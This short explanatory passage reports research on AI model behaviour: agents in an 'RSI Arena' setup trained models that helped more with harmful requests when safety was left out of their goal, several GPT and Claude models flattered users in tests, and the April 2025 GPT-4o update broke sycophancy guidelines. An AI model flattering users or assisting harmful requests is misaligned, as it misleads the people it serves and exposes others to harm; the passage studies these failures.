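Omissions from a written goal can matter too. *RSI Arena* asked its agents to train the strongest possible model, without mentioning safety. Three of the ten models the agents trained gave more help with harmful requests than the base model did, though the base model was also less able to give useful answers of any kind.

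Models from both companies follow the guidance on flattery unevenly. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 often praised too much in Vennemeyer and colleagues' tests, while the newer GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 didn't favour the user in the disputes Isley and colleagues tested. Neither study graded replies against the companies' documents, so the results don't measure how often the models comply with them.

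The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is more direct evidence. It broke the guidelines against sycophancy in an earlier version of the Model Spec, and no test before release checked for sycophancy.
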